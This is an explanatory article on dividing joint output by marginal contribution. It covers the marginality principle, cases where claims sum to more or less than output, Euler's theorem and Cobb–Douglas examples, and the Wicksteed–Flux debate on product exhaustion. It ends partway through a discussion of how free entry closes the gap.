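# Sharing joint output by marginal contribution: the marginality principle and the adding-up problem

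## Joint output, sharing rules and marginal contributions

When several people or things produce something together, somebody has to decide how much of the result goes to each. A firm does this when it sets wages. A public agency does it when it divides the cost of a dam that serves navigation, flood control and electric power among those purposes. Economists and game theorists treat these as versions of a single problem. They define a sharing rule, a formula that takes the facts of production and returns a share for each participant, and ask what properties the shares have.

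The marginality principle is one of those properties. The economist H. Peyton Young stated in *Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988) that each factor of production's share of joint output should depend only on that factor's own contribution to output. This is a strong requirement, even though it sounds obvious, and the simplest rules that meet it usually hand out more or less than there is to share.

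Young explained in *Cost Allocation* (1985) that such problems are awkward because the shares must add up to exactly the total, yet nothing in the facts ties any part of the total to a particular participant. Two people who carry a piano upstairs together have no separate outputs to measure, as they would if they had dug potatoes in separate rows and could weigh their sacks.

### Units, coalitions and worth

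A unit is anything that receives a share, such as a worker, an input, a division of a company, or a purpose that a project serves. Suppose two units, Ann and Ben, run a furniture workshop. Ann alone makes 10 a day, while Ben alone makes 0 because he can finish furniture but cannot build it. Together they make 20 a day, which they have to split.

A coalition is any subset of the units, including a single unit or none. Its worth is what it could produce without the other units. In the workshop, the coalition of Ann alone has a worth of 10, Ben alone 0, the pair 20 and the empty coalition 0. Game theorists write $v(S)$ for the worth of a coalition $S$ and $N$ for the set of all units, so here $v(N)=20$. A sharing rule of this kind uses only these numbers. Facts such as who owns the tools or who has children to feed affect the shares only if somebody builds them into the worths.

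Assigning a worth to each group of workers takes some judgement. Stovall (2021), in *Fair Compensation*, considers a car dealership whose manager assigns salespeople to shifts, some busier than others. The worth of a group of salespeople is what they could sell together under the best assignment. A single worker's worth is then what she would sell as the dealership's only salesperson. This may be very different from what she would earn if she quit, since the firm owns the showroom and the cars.

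### Marginal contributions

A unit's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the coalition's worth when the unit joins, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. De Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, describe the same quantity as the loss to the remaining members if the unit leaves. A unit has one marginal contribution for each coalition it could join, so Ann and Ben have two each.

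| Joining | Ann adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| The other worker | 20 | 10 |

Ann either takes part fully or not at all, so "marginal" does not mean a small change here. For inputs that vary by degree, such as hours or fuel, economists use the marginal product, the extra output per small extra amount of the input.

A unit's last-unit contribution is its marginal contribution to the group of all the others, or how much output would fall if it left. Without Ann the workshop makes 0, so her contribution is 20. Without Ben it makes 10, so his is 10. The two figures sum to 30, but the workshop makes only 20. This is because Ann and Ben make 10 more together than they make separately, and that extra 10 disappears if either of them leaves, so both figures include it.

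Last-unit contributions can also add up to less than the total. Stovall gives productivity figures for two workers and two tasks, which can be read as cars sold on a busy shift and a slow one. The weaker seller would sell 2 cars on the busy shift and 1 on the slow shift, and the stronger would sell 5 and 3. The manager sells the most cars, 6, by putting the stronger seller on the busy shift. If the stronger seller leaves, the weaker one moves to the busy shift and sells 2, so the stronger seller's last-unit contribution is 4, despite having sold 5. The weaker seller's is 1. The sum is 5, one car short of the total. These two workers can partly replace each other, whereas Ann and Ben need each other.

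All of this assumes that a coalition's worth is a single number that does not depend on what outsiders do. De Clippel and Serrano point out that this assumption often fails. A cartel's profit, for example, depends on how far its competitors cooperate with each other. When the grouping of outsiders matters, each unit in a group of three has seven numbers to track instead of four. A unit's "own" contribution is also less clear, because when a unit leaves one coalition to join another, the first coalition loses the unit's help and may also be hurt by the new alliance. De Clippel and Serrano use "marginal contribution" only for the loss of the unit's help.

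### Full distribution, symmetry and returns to scale

Full distribution is the requirement that shares sum to total output. The workshop's output is 20, so shares of 12 and 8 meet the requirement, while shares of 12 and 10 exceed the total by 2. Game theorists call this requirement efficiency, and the usual reason for it is that any undistributed output could have gone to somebody without anyone else getting less. Stovall takes up the objection that it leaves nothing for a firm's owner. One answer is to count the owner as a unit. Another is to set aside a fixed fraction for the owner first. If the workshop's owner keeps a quarter, Ann and Ben's shares must sum to the remaining 15.

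Symmetry means that units which contribute identically to every coalition receive equal shares. Suppose Ben learned to build and could also make 10 alone, while the pair still made 20. Each would add 10 to any coalition, and if all the output were distributed, each would get 10. Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji (2016), in *Measuring and Decomposing the Distance to the Shapley Wage Function with Limited Data*, apply the same condition to wages and interpret it as a ban on discrimination between workers who are interchangeable in production.

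Returns to scale describe how output responds when all inputs grow in the same proportion. If ten weavers on ten looms make 100 metres of cloth a day and twenty weavers on twenty looms make 200 metres, returns are constant. At 230 metres they are increasing, and at 170 decreasing. If an eleventh weaver would add 6 metres to the original 100, labour's marginal product is roughly 6 metres, and the ten weavers' share by marginal product is 60 metres. Whether this and the looms' share add up to exactly 100 metres depends on returns to scale. *Economic essays*, a collection in honour of the economist John Bates Clark, reports the proof that they do when output grows in proportion to the inputs, and notes that otherwise the sum may differ from total output.

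### The marginality principle

The exact version of the principle compares two situations with the same units, such as the workshop this year and next year. Write $v$ and $w$ for the worths in the two situations and $\varphi_i$ for the share that a rule assigns to unit $i$. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, state the condition as follows:

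$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\ \text{ for every } S \text{ without } i \ \Rightarrow\ \varphi_i(v)=\varphi_i(w).$$

If a unit's marginal contributions are the same in two situations, then its share is the same in both.

Next year Ben improves and makes 10 alone, and he and Ann make 30 together. Ann still makes 10 alone and still adds 20 (30 − 10) when she joins Ben. Her marginal contributions have not changed, so under the marginality principle her share must stay the same. If the shares must also sum to the total, Ben gets all of the extra 10.

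The marginality principle compares one unit with itself in two situations, and it does not determine which of two units should get more. People easily confuse it with the looser idea that whoever contributes more should get more, which compares two units in the same situation. A rule that paid every unit 100 minus its last-unit contribution would satisfy the principle, even though it would pay the most useful worker the least. Young accordingly described marginality, in a passage that Basteck and Huettner quote, as "a type of independence condition rather than a monotonicity condition".

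Strong monotonicity, the directional version of marginality, requires that a unit's share not fall when none of its marginal contributions falls. It implies marginality because, if a unit's contributions are identical in two situations, its share cannot fall in moving from either one to the other, so it must be equal in both. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, used strong monotonicity to single out one sharing rule, and observed at the end that the proof needed only the assumption that a unit's share depends on its own marginal contributions.

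### Why the principle appeals

Young noted in 1988 that in a perfectly competitive market a labourer's wage equals the marginal product of labour, and that anyone who accepts competitive markets need not ask whether this is just. But the idea that reward should follow contribution also appeals to people independently of any theory of competition. Young therefore asked what compensation according to contribution could mean where people cooperate and no market sets the wage, as with two partners in a workshop or the divisions of a company that share a computer system.

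*Marginal Productivity Theory versus ...* (2025) quotes the philosopher John Rawls on the appeal of sharing output by marginal contribution. If each factor of production receives what it adds to output, a worker gets the full value of the results of his labour, and "offhand this strikes us as fair". Rawls's "offhand" signals a reservation, and whether this first impression survives moral scrutiny is a separate question.

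The marginality principle also makes a unit's share independent of changes that leave its own contributions the same. Ann's pay does not change when Ben takes a course or forgets what he learned, as long as her contributions stay the same. Nor does she have a reason to lobby over how Ben's solo output is recorded, provided the record of what she adds does not change.

The principle protects Ann's share from changes in what Ben can make without her, but not from changes in what they can make together, because what she adds depends on whom she joins. Suppose Ben gets better at finishing Ann's furniture and at nothing else. He still makes 0 alone, but the pair now makes 30. Ann's marginal contribution to Ben has risen from 20 to 30, though she has done nothing new, and the principle allows her share to rise with it.

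Equal division fails the test because it gives Ann 10 when the workshop makes 20 and 15 when Ben's improvement brings the total to 30, although her contributions are 10 and 20 in both years. If Ben later loses that improvement, Ann loses 5 even though her own contributions haven't changed. Young pointed out in 1985 that equal division does have a weaker property, which is that if the worth of one coalition rises and nothing else changes, no member of that coalition loses.

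Some economists think marginality is too strong a condition. Basteck and Huettner find it possibly counterintuitive that a unit's share should be independent of the wider economic environment, especially when total output changes dramatically. They propose a weaker condition, constrained marginality, under which a unit's share must stay the same only if its marginal contributions and the total are both unchanged. Equal division satisfies this condition trivially, since an equal share changes only when the total does. If the workshop's output grew tenfold through Ben's solo talent, many people would think it fair for Ann to get some of the increase, but under the marginality principle her share would not change.

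### Choosing the unit

These definitions don't specify what the units are, and the choice of units can change the shares. Young's example is a mathematician who flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago. The round trip costs 540 dollars, which the three sponsors have to share. If they split it equally, each pays 180 dollars.

Now suppose the traveller gives three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago. Splitting the fare equally by lecture charges 90 dollars for each, so Boston pays 270, New York 180 and Chicago 90. The trip and the fare have not changed, but Chicago's bill has halved, and Boston pays more than the 180 dollars a separate trip there would have cost.

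Marginal contributions, like equal shares, depend on the choice of unit. If the units are sponsors, dropping Boston cuts the fare from 540 to 480 dollars, so Boston's last-unit contribution to cost is 60 dollars. If the units are lectures, dropping any one Boston lecture saves nothing, because the traveller still has to go there for the other two. Each Boston lecture then has a last-unit contribution of zero, and the 60 dollars is not assigned to any of them. Young thought the right unit depends on the context, and mentioned minutes of lecture time as another candidate. A company faces the same decision when it chooses whether to credit a department or each person in it.

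### Turning costs into savings

The lecture tour divides a cost and the workshop divides an output, but a simple conversion brings the two together. Let $c(S)$ be the cost of serving coalition $S$. Its savings are what its members would spend separately, less what they spend together:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}c(\{i\})-c(S).$$

Treat the savings as the output, and everything defined above applies.

| Sponsors served | Fare (dollars) | Savings (dollars) |
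|---|---|---|
| New York | 120 | 0 |
| Boston | 180 | 0 |
| Chicago | 420 | 0 |
| New York and Boston | 180 | 120 |
| New York and Chicago | 480 | 60 |
| Boston and Chicago | 510 | 90 |
| All three | 540 | 180 |

Three separate trips would cost 720 dollars, so the joint tour saves 180. The last-unit contributions to savings are 90 for New York, 120 for Boston and 60 for Chicago. They sum to 270, more than the 180 available, just as Ann's and Ben's figures summed to more than 20.

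The sums to be shared can be large. Young reproduces cost data for the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US federal agency that built dams for navigation, flood control and power from the 1930s. Separate projects for the three purposes would have cost about 554 million dollars and a joint project about 413 million, leaving savings of about 142 million to allocate.

Each sponsor's bill is its solo fare minus its share of the savings. Converting between costs and savings preserves marginality. A sponsor's marginal contribution to savings is its solo cost minus its marginal contribution to cost, so if its cost contributions stay the same, its savings contributions do too. Some rules, though, produce different bills depending on whether they divide the savings or the cost. Splitting the savings equally gives each sponsor 60 dollars, which leaves bills of 60 for New York, 120 for Boston and 360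 for Chicago, while splitting the cost equally charges each of them 180. Young calls a rule covariant if such a change of baseline leaves the final bills the same. Most of the methods he surveys are covariant, but equal division is not.

### Four obvious rules

The workshop example is enough to test whether the simplest rules satisfy both marginality and full distribution. The table lists Ann's pay and then Ben's, before and after Ben's improvement.

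| Rule | Output of 20 | Output of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay each what he or she makes alone | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Pay each the last-unit contribution | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Divide equally | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
| Divide in proportion to last-unit contributions | 13.3 + 6.7 = 20 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

Under the two rules that pay each person an unadjusted marginal contribution, Ann's pay stays fixed when Ben improves, but the payments don't add up to the total output. Under the two rules whose payments do add up, her pay changes when Ben improves. Proportional division is one of these, so it breaks the marginality principle even though it gives more to whoever contributes more.

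The gap can be far wider than in the workshop. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a group that produces 1 if everyone takes part and 0 if anyone is missing. Every member's last-unit contribution is then 1, so ten members have claims of 10 on an output of 1. Young concluded that individual marginal contributions generally sum to total output only in very special cases. Outside those cases, the obvious rules each break one of the two requirements. Paying the contributions as they stand breaks full distribution, and scaling them to fit breaks the marginality principle.

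## Checking whether marginal products add up to total output

The ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day on ten looms. One more weaver would add about 6 metres, so the weavers' share by marginal product is about 60 metres. If one more loom would also add about 6 metres, the looms' share is about 60 metres too, and the two shares total about 120 metres, more than the 100 produced. Whether the shares exceed output depends on how output responds when weavers and looms increase together. A theorem of the mathematician Leonhard Euler gives the exact relation for a large class of production functions.

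### Euler's theorem

A production function $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ gives the output from quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of the inputs. It is homogeneous of degree $r$ if multiplying every input by the same positive number $t$ multiplies output by $t^r$:

$$f(tx_1,\dots,tx_n)=t^r f(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Degree 1 means constant returns to scale. A higher degree means increasing returns, and a degree between 0 and 1 means decreasing returns. If twenty weavers on twenty looms make 230 metres, $r$ is about 1.2, because $2^{1.2}$ is about 2.30.

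Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, derives the theorem by differentiating both sides with respect to $t$. On the left, a small increase in $t$ raises each input $i$ in proportion to $x_i$, and each of these increases adds output at the rate of that input's marginal product, $f_i$. On the right, the derivative of $t^r$ is $rt^{r-1}$. So

$$\sum_i x_i f_i(tx_1,\dots,tx_n)=r\,t^{r-1}f(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

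Setting $t=1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i x_i f_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)=r\,f(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The left side is the sum of the inputs' claims, so the claims always total $r$ times output. At $r=1.2$, they total 120% of output, as in the weaving shed.

Osborne also proves the converse. If the equation holds at every combination of inputs, the derivative of $f(tx)/t^r$ with respect to $t$ is zero. The ratio therefore stays at its value for $t=1$, which is $f(x)$, so the function is homogeneous of degree $r$. Marginal products thus add up to output at every level of production only if returns to scale are constant throughout.

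### Three Cobb–Douglas cases, and a simple product

The Cobb–Douglas function is $Y=Ax^ay^b$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two inputs and $A$, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. *An axiomatic nonparametric production function estimator* (Yagi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the form economists most commonly use to estimate production. Multiplying both inputs by $t$ multiplies output by $t^{a+b}$, so its degree of homogeneity is $a+b$. The marginal product of $x$ is $aY/x$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives a claim of $aY$. Each input's claim is therefore a fraction of output equal to its exponent, however much of the input the firm uses.

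| Exponent on each input | Effect on output of doubling both inputs | Each claim, as a share of output | Both claims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 1.74 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | × 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | × 2.30 | 60% | 120% |

A firm that pays both claims in full has a fifth of its output left over if each exponent is 0.4, and falls short by a fifth of its output if each is 0.6.

When both exponents are 1, output is the product of the two inputs. Suppose a print shop runs 5 presses for 8 hours a day, and each press prints one batch an hour, making 40 batches. Another press would add 8 batches, so crediting each press with its marginal product gives the presses 5 × 8 = 40 batches. Another hour would add 5 batches, so the hours are credited with 8 × 5 = 40. Both calculations are correct, and each credits one input with the entire output. The shop would also print nothing if it had no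 presses or ran for no hours.

### When returns change with scale

Many functions are not homogeneous of any degree. Osborne's example is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2^2$. Doubling both inputs doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so no single degree $r$ works for all inputs.

The test still works at any particular combination of inputs. Divide the sum of the claims by output:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\frac{\sum_i x_i f_i(x)}{f(x)}.$$

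Economists call this ratio the elasticity of scale. It is approximately the percentage by which output rises when every input rises by 1%. This follows from the derivation above, because the derivative of $f(tx)$ at $t=1$ is the sum of the claims whether or not $f$ is homogeneous. Flux made a similar point in *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed's Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws* (1894), where he suggested considering only input multiples close to one. In Osborne's example, when one unit of each input is used, output is 2 and the claims are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 1.5. With three units of each, output is 12 and the claims are 3 and 18, so the ratio is 1.75.

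The ratio can also pass from above one to below one as a business grows. Suppose that $L$ workers and $K$ machines produce

$$Y=\frac{100\,LK}{100+LK}.$$

| Workers and machines | Output | Labour's claim | Machines' claim | Claims ÷ output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 20 | 16 | 16 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 10 of each | 50 | 25 | 25 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 20 of each | 80 | 16 | 16 | 0.4 | 4 |

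With the same technology, the claims exceed output by 12 at the smallest size and fall short of it by 48 at the largest. They match output only at the middle size, where output per worker is also highest. These coincide because, when inputs grow in fixed proportions, output per unit of input rises while the ratio of claims to output is above one and falls once it is below one.

In *The Ultra-Passum Law. The Regular Ultra-Passum Law*, Ragnar Frisch (1965) treated this pattern as a law of production and called the ratio the passus coefficient. Yagi and colleagues give the usual reasons for it. Small firms gain from specialisation and learning as they grow, while large ones run short of ideal inputs and become harder to manage. A Cobb–Douglas function with constant exponents cannot reproduce the pattern, because its exponents have the same sum at every size. Estimating such a function from a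 mixture of small and large firms therefore gives a single sum for all of them.

The mix of inputs matters too. In data on Japanese cardboard makers from 1997 to 2007, Yagi and colleagues found that the most productive size depended on how much capital a firm used per worker. Two firms could therefore be the same size, with one below its most productive size and the other above it.

Chen, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigidity Theorem for Flat Graph Hypersurfaces ...*, study a version of Cobb–Douglas in which the exponents vary with the proportions of the inputs but not with their overall scale. The exponents at a given mix still sum to the elasticity of scale, so adding them up is a valid test of the total. But a single exponent no longer equals the input's claim as a share of output, because using more of one input changes the proportions and therefore all the exponents. Reading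 individual shares off the exponents could give the wrong share for every input even when the total is right.

### The size of the gap in real firms

A firm's costs offer another way to measure the ratio. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, note that returns to scale equal average cost divided by marginal cost. To see why, take a firm that minimises its costs, can adjust all its inputs and has no influence over their prices. It hires each input until the input's price equals marginal cost times marginal product. Multiply both sides by the quantity of the input and add up over all the inputs. Total cost then equals marginal cost times the sum of the claims, and dividing by marginal cost times output gives

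$$\frac{\text{average cost}}{\text{marginal cost}}=\frac{\text{sum of claims}}{\text{output}}.$$

If the average unit costs 12 dollars to make and one more would cost 10, the claims add up to 120% of output. Fernald and colleagues name fixed and overhead costs as one source of increasing returns, since these raise average cost but not marginal cost.

Estimates of returns to scale for real firms are mostly much closer to one. Kariel and Savagar (2024), in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity*, used records of about 50,000 UK firms a year and added up the estimated percentage responses of output to capital, labour and materials. The totals range from 1.03 to 1.09 and have risen since 1997. *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (2025) cites recent evidence that returns to scale are at most 1.05, and Kariel and Savagar mention that Gao and Kehrig found slightly decreasing returns in US manufacturing.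 On these figures, paying every input its marginal product would give a total that differs from output by a few per cent in a typical firm. However, Kariel and Savagar assume that the inputs they observe exclude fixed costs, and counting those would widen the gap.

A gap of a few per cent of output can also be a larger percentage of what workers and owners have to divide. Suppose output is 100 and claims total 105, of which 50 belong to suppliers of materials. After the suppliers are paid, workers and owners have claims of 55 on the remaining 50, an excess of 10%.

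### Units that join or leave whole

For units such as the furniture makers Ann and Ben, we add up their claims as last-unit contributions, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, where $N\setminus\{i\}$ is everyone except unit $i$. Young (1979), in *The Market Value of a Game*, observed that this setting is closely related to the divisible one, since the worths of coalitions form a production function whose inputs are the units themselves.

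Whether last-unit contributions exceed total output depends on how a unit's marginal contribution changes with the size of the group it joins. Suppose first that contributions grow, or at least never shrink, as the group gets larger. That is, whenever coalition $S$ is part of coalition $T$ and unit $i$ is in neither,

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \le\ v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T).$$

Game theorists call this a convex game. Line the units up in any order and let them join one at a time. Write $m_i$ for what unit $i$ adds to those who joined before it. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "marginal vector" for the resulting list. Because an empty coalition produces nothing and everybody has joined by the end, these additions sum to exactly $v(N)$. Each unit joined some part of the group of all the others, so by assumption it added no more than it would add to that whole group. Hence

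$$v(N)=\sum_i m_i\ \le\ \sum_i\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr],$$

and last-unit contributions sum to at least total output. If contributions shrink, or at least never grow, as the group gets larger, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed, and last-unit contributions sum to at most total output.

Two workshops, each with three identical workers, illustrate both results. Output is the square of the number of workers in one workshop and the square root of that number in the other.

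| Workers | Output (square) | Newest worker adds | Output (square root) | Newest worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1.73 | 0.32 |

Since the workers are identical, output would fall by the same amount whichever one left. In the first workshop that amount is 5, so the claims total 15 on an output of 9. In the second it is about 0.32, so the claims total about 0.95 on an output of 1.73.

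Treating labour as divisible would give somewhat different figures. The derivative of the square at three workers is 6, so the claims would total 18 instead of 15. Removing a whole worker reduces output by 5 rather than 6, because marginal product falls as the worker withdraws. The difference shrinks relative to output in large groups. With 100 workers, the last-unit contributions are 199 each, so the claims total 1.99 times output, while Euler's theorem gives exactly 2.

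The proof doesn't apply when a person's marginal contribution rises and then falls as the group grows, so the contributions have to be added up and compared with the total. Young describes a nightclub owner who wants to hire singers from a pool of three. The trio is worth 1,000 dollars, the soprano and alto 900, the soprano and contralto 800, and the alto and contralto 400. The soprano is worth 80 alone, adds 850 to the alto, and adds 600 to the other two together, so her contribution first rises and then falls. The last-unit contributions are 600 for the soprano, 200 for the alto and 100 for the contralto, which sum to 900, or 100 less than the trio is worth.

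### Scale and complementarity

Claims sometimes exceed output because of complementarity rather than increasing returns to scale. Complementarity means that units or inputs are more productive together than apart.

For inputs that vary by degree, only scale affects the total. Take the Cobb–Douglas function with exponents of 0.5. The inputs are complements, since more looms make each weaver more productive, yet the claims add up exactly. Gonçalo Fonseca derives a corollary of Euler's theorem that explains how this is possible. Under constant returns, for every input $j$,

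$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}=0.$$

In the weaving example, adding 1% more weavers lowers the marginal product of labour by about half a per cent, and adding 1% more looms raises it by the same amount. The two effects cancel no matter how strongly the inputs depend on each other. In Osborne's function $x_1+x_2^2$, by contrast, neither input affects the other's marginal product, so there is no complementarity, but the claims exceed output whenever the second input is used.

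Complementarity starts to affect the sum when whole units are removed. Suppose output is the square root of the product of the number of weavers and the number of looms, which again has constant returns, and that each weaver and each loom is a separate unit. One weaver with one loom makes 1. Removing either reduces output to 0, so each has a last-unit contribution of 1, and their claims add up to twice the output. Their marginal products, which measure the effect of a small change, are one half each.

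With ten weavers and ten looms, the twenty last-unit contributions sum to 10.26 on an output of 10. With a hundred of each, they sum to 100.25 on an output of 100. The excess falls from 2.6% of output to 0.25% because removing one weaver from a hundred hardly changes the number of looms per weaver. If both exponents were 0.6 instead, an excess of about 20% would remain however many units there were, because of increasing returns to scale.

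Ann and Ben's last-unit contributions sum to 30 on an output of 20 because the two depend on each other. The excess doesn't show that a larger workshop would be more productive, since hiring a second pair just like them might bring total output to exactly 40. An employer who mistook the excess for increasing returns could expand for no good reason.

### Why the same output enters several claims

In the workshop where output is the square of the number of workers, the claims exceed output because gains from cooperation are counted more than once. Each of the three workers alone would make 1, which accounts for 3 of the 9 units of output. Each of the three possible pairs would make 4, or 2 more than its members would make separately, and these gains account for the other 6. When a worker leaves, the workshop loses 1 unit of solo output and the gains from two pairs, so the loss is 1 + 2 + 2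 = 5. The sum of the three losses counts solo output once and the gains from pairs twice, which gives 3 + 12 = 15. A gain that needed all three workers would be counted three times.

The same error with the sign reversed makes the claims add up to less than total output. In the square-root workshop, two workers make 1.41 together, although each would make 1 alone, so their efforts overlap by 0.59. If either leaves, the other makes up part of the loss, so each has a last-unit contribution of only 0.41. The overlap is subtracted once from output but twice from the sum of the claims, once for each worker, which leaves the claims 0.59 short of output.

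When inputs are divisible, both claims include the print shop's 40 batches for a similar reason. Each claim also counts every unit of an input at what one more unit would add now. Osborne shows that if a function has degree $r$, its marginal products have degree $r-1$. At $r=1.2$, doubling every input raises every marginal product by about 15%. Paying every unit the new marginal product, including units that added less when the business was smaller, would take more output than the business produces.

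For a production function of known degree $r$, multiplying every claim by $1/r$ makes the claims add up to total output. In the weaving shed, the constant is 1/1.2, which reduces both claims from 60 metres to 50. The same constant works at every scale as long as the technology keeps that degree.

No single multiple works across different situations. The example with workers and machines needs a multiple of 0.625 at the smallest size, 1 at the middle size and 2.5 at the largest. Ann and Ben need two-thirds this year and three-quarters after Ben's improvement. Workers who have no effect on each other's output need exactly 1.

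Firms in the same industry would also need different multiples. In *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, Hubmer, Chan and colleagues studied firms in thirteen countries and found substantial, mostly persistent differences in returns to scale within industries, with higher returns in larger firms. An industry-wide multiple would therefore tend to make large firms promise more than their output and small firms less. A firm could recalculate its multiple every year to fit its output, but then Ann's pay would depend on Ben's contributions again.

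### Running the test

1. Compute the claims. For an input that varies by degree, multiply its quantity by its marginal product. For a unit that takes part whole or not at all, subtract what the others would produce without it from total output.
2. Add up the claims of all the units, including any whose owners are not asking for a share.
3. Subtract total output from the sum. *1-convex extensions of incomplete cooperative games and the average value* (2021) calls the difference, for whole units, the gap.
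4. Read the sign. If the gap is positive, paying every claim in full would cost more than the units produce. If it is negative, some output would be left over. A gap of zero means that the claims fit the total in this situation, but a change in scale, in the mix of inputs or in the units taking part could open one up.

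## When competition makes marginal products add up

In early nineteenth-century economic theory, the shares of land, labour and capital automatically added up to total output, because one class received whatever the others left. HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, a survey of the debate, describes the version that began with David Ricardo and his contemporaries. Farmers hire labourers to work a fixed amount of land, and each labourer adds less output than the one before. They stop hiring when another labourer would add less than the wage, and the landowner takes what remains as rent.

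Suppose one labourer on a field produces 10, two produce 18 and three produce 24. At a wage of 6, the farmer hires three labourers, wages total 18 and the remaining 6 is rent. At a wage of 7, the farmer hires only two, wages total 14 and the remaining 4 is rent. The shares add up at any wage because rent is defined as output minus wages.

Only one class's share at a time can be explained as the residual, meaning what is left of output after the other shares are paid. The American economist Francis Walker treated wages as the residual, but he took rent from the existing theory, which treated rent as the residual. In *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* (1894), Wicksteed pointed out that this gives two equations with the same content. If output is 24, "wages are 24 minus rent" and "rent is 24 minus wages" are both true of every possible division.

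Around 1890 John Bates Clark and the English economist John Hobson saw that the reasoning about labour applied equally to land. A farmer with a fixed number of labourers could add land until the product of the last acre just covered its rent. But if marginal product determines every share, no class simply receives whatever remains, and the shares might add up to more or less than output. Clark asserted that they would equal output, but the HET Website describes his proof as loose.

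### Wicksteed's proof and Flux's shortcut

Philip Wicksteed, a Unitarian minister who also lectured on economics, tried to prove that the factors' shares exactly exhaust the product when each share is the factor's marginal product multiplied by its quantity. Economists had explained rent by the fertility of land and interest by how people value the future against the present. Wicksteed argued that nobody could add up shares that rested on such different measures, so he used the same measure for every factor.

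His proof started from the usual theory of rent. Economists drew their diagrams for one acre and applied them to a farm of any size, and he showed that they were tacitly assuming that $m$ times the land, labour and equipment gives $m$ times the crop.

Three labourers on one field produce 24. If they had half a field more, there would be two labourers per field, so each full field would yield 18 and the total would be 27. The extra half-field adds 3, so land's marginal product is 6 per field, the same as the landowner's residual at a wage of 6. If larger farms were more productive and the total were 30 instead, land's marginal product would be 12 per field, and a rent of 6 would be only half of it.

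Wicksteed took several pages of curves and algebra to prove this in general. Flatau, in *Jevons's One Great Disciple*, reports that the archives contain copious notes by Wicksteed's mathematical assistant, but no sign that Wicksteed knew of Euler's theorem. Flux gave a shorter proof in his review the same year. Wicksteed's assumption makes the production function homogeneous of degree one, so the result follows from Euler's theorem in one line. This proof also lets each kind of labour, machine and land enter separately, whereas Wicksteed had combined everything except land into a single unit of "capital-plus-labour".

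Flux did not accept that the proof made the older view of rent obsolete. If the residual and the marginal product are equal, both descriptions of rent are equally true. He still thought it useful to call rent a surplus, because nobody can readily increase the supply of land when its price rises.

### Wicksteed's doubts about his assumption

Wicksteed saw that his assumption was safer for physical output than for earnings, which are what people in a business divide. If a farmer repeats exactly the same physical conditions, the same amount of wheat will grow again. But doubling the earnings from wheat also requires new customers who will pay the old price. Wicksteed called the assumption "manifestly false" in the case of a monopoly.

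He gave a formula for the difference. If an industry sells $x$ units at a price $f(x)$, selling a small extra amount $h$ brings in $h f(x)$ but lowers the price of the original $x$ units, which costs the sellers $-h x f'(x)$. A monopolist bears all of that loss, while a firm that makes one $q$th of the industry's output bears one $q$th of it.

Suppose an industry sells 1,000 units at 10 dollars, and each additional unit lowers the price by half a cent. If a monopolist expands all inputs and output by 1%, it sells 1,010 units at 9.95 dollars, and its revenue rises by only about 0.5%. If one of a hundred equal firms expands by 1%, its revenue rises by about 0.995%. Wicksteed concluded that the assumption that the product grows in proportion to the inputs was "never theoretically correct" for the commercial product, but close enough under ordinary competition. He added that he had not established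 a strong presumption that it held in industries controlled by a few firms.

A few pages later, Wicksteed nevertheless called his law "perfectly general" and extended it to Robinson Crusoe's island and to Indian villages ruled by custom. Part of his confidence came from how he treated the person who runs the business. If this person buys the other factors at prices that turn out too high or too low, Wicksteed counted the loss or gain as payment for risk and for a special speculating ability, which he added to the list of factors. This brings back the weakness he had found in the theory of rent, because unless somebody can measure speculating ability separately, its share is just what remains after the other factors are paid.

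Vilfredo Pareto and Francis Edgeworth disputed Wicksteed's claim that the law was general. According to the HET Website, both thought constant returns much less common than he supposed, because of monopoly and equipment that firms cannot divide. Edgeworth compared Wicksteed to an ancient sage for whom justice was a perfect cube, writing that "rational conduct is a homogeneous function, adds the modern savant". He also doubted that the law covered entrepreneurs. Unlike a labourer, an entrepreneur doesn't sell his hours, so no market makes his income equal those hours multiplied by their marginal product.

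Wicksteed gave up the assumption but kept the conclusion, which then needed a different proof. In his foreword to the 1932 reprint of the essay, Lionel Robbins explained that Wicksteed had inserted a note into the copies he circulated, referring readers to a later book for a treatment that did not use the assumption. Robbins denied that Wicksteed had ever withdrawn the conclusion.

### How free entry closes the gap

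The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell explained how competition can make marginal products add up to total output. Suppose anyone can either hire out their labour or land for its marginal product, or hire the other factors and keep what remains after paying them. If the remainder is larger than the marginal product, everyone will want to be an employer, and if it is smaller, no one will. The arrangement can last only where the two are equal.

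In the example where $L$ workers and $K$ machines produce $100LK/(100+LK)$, a firm with 20 of each makes 80. Paying each worker and machine its marginal product of 0.8 leaves 48 for the owner.

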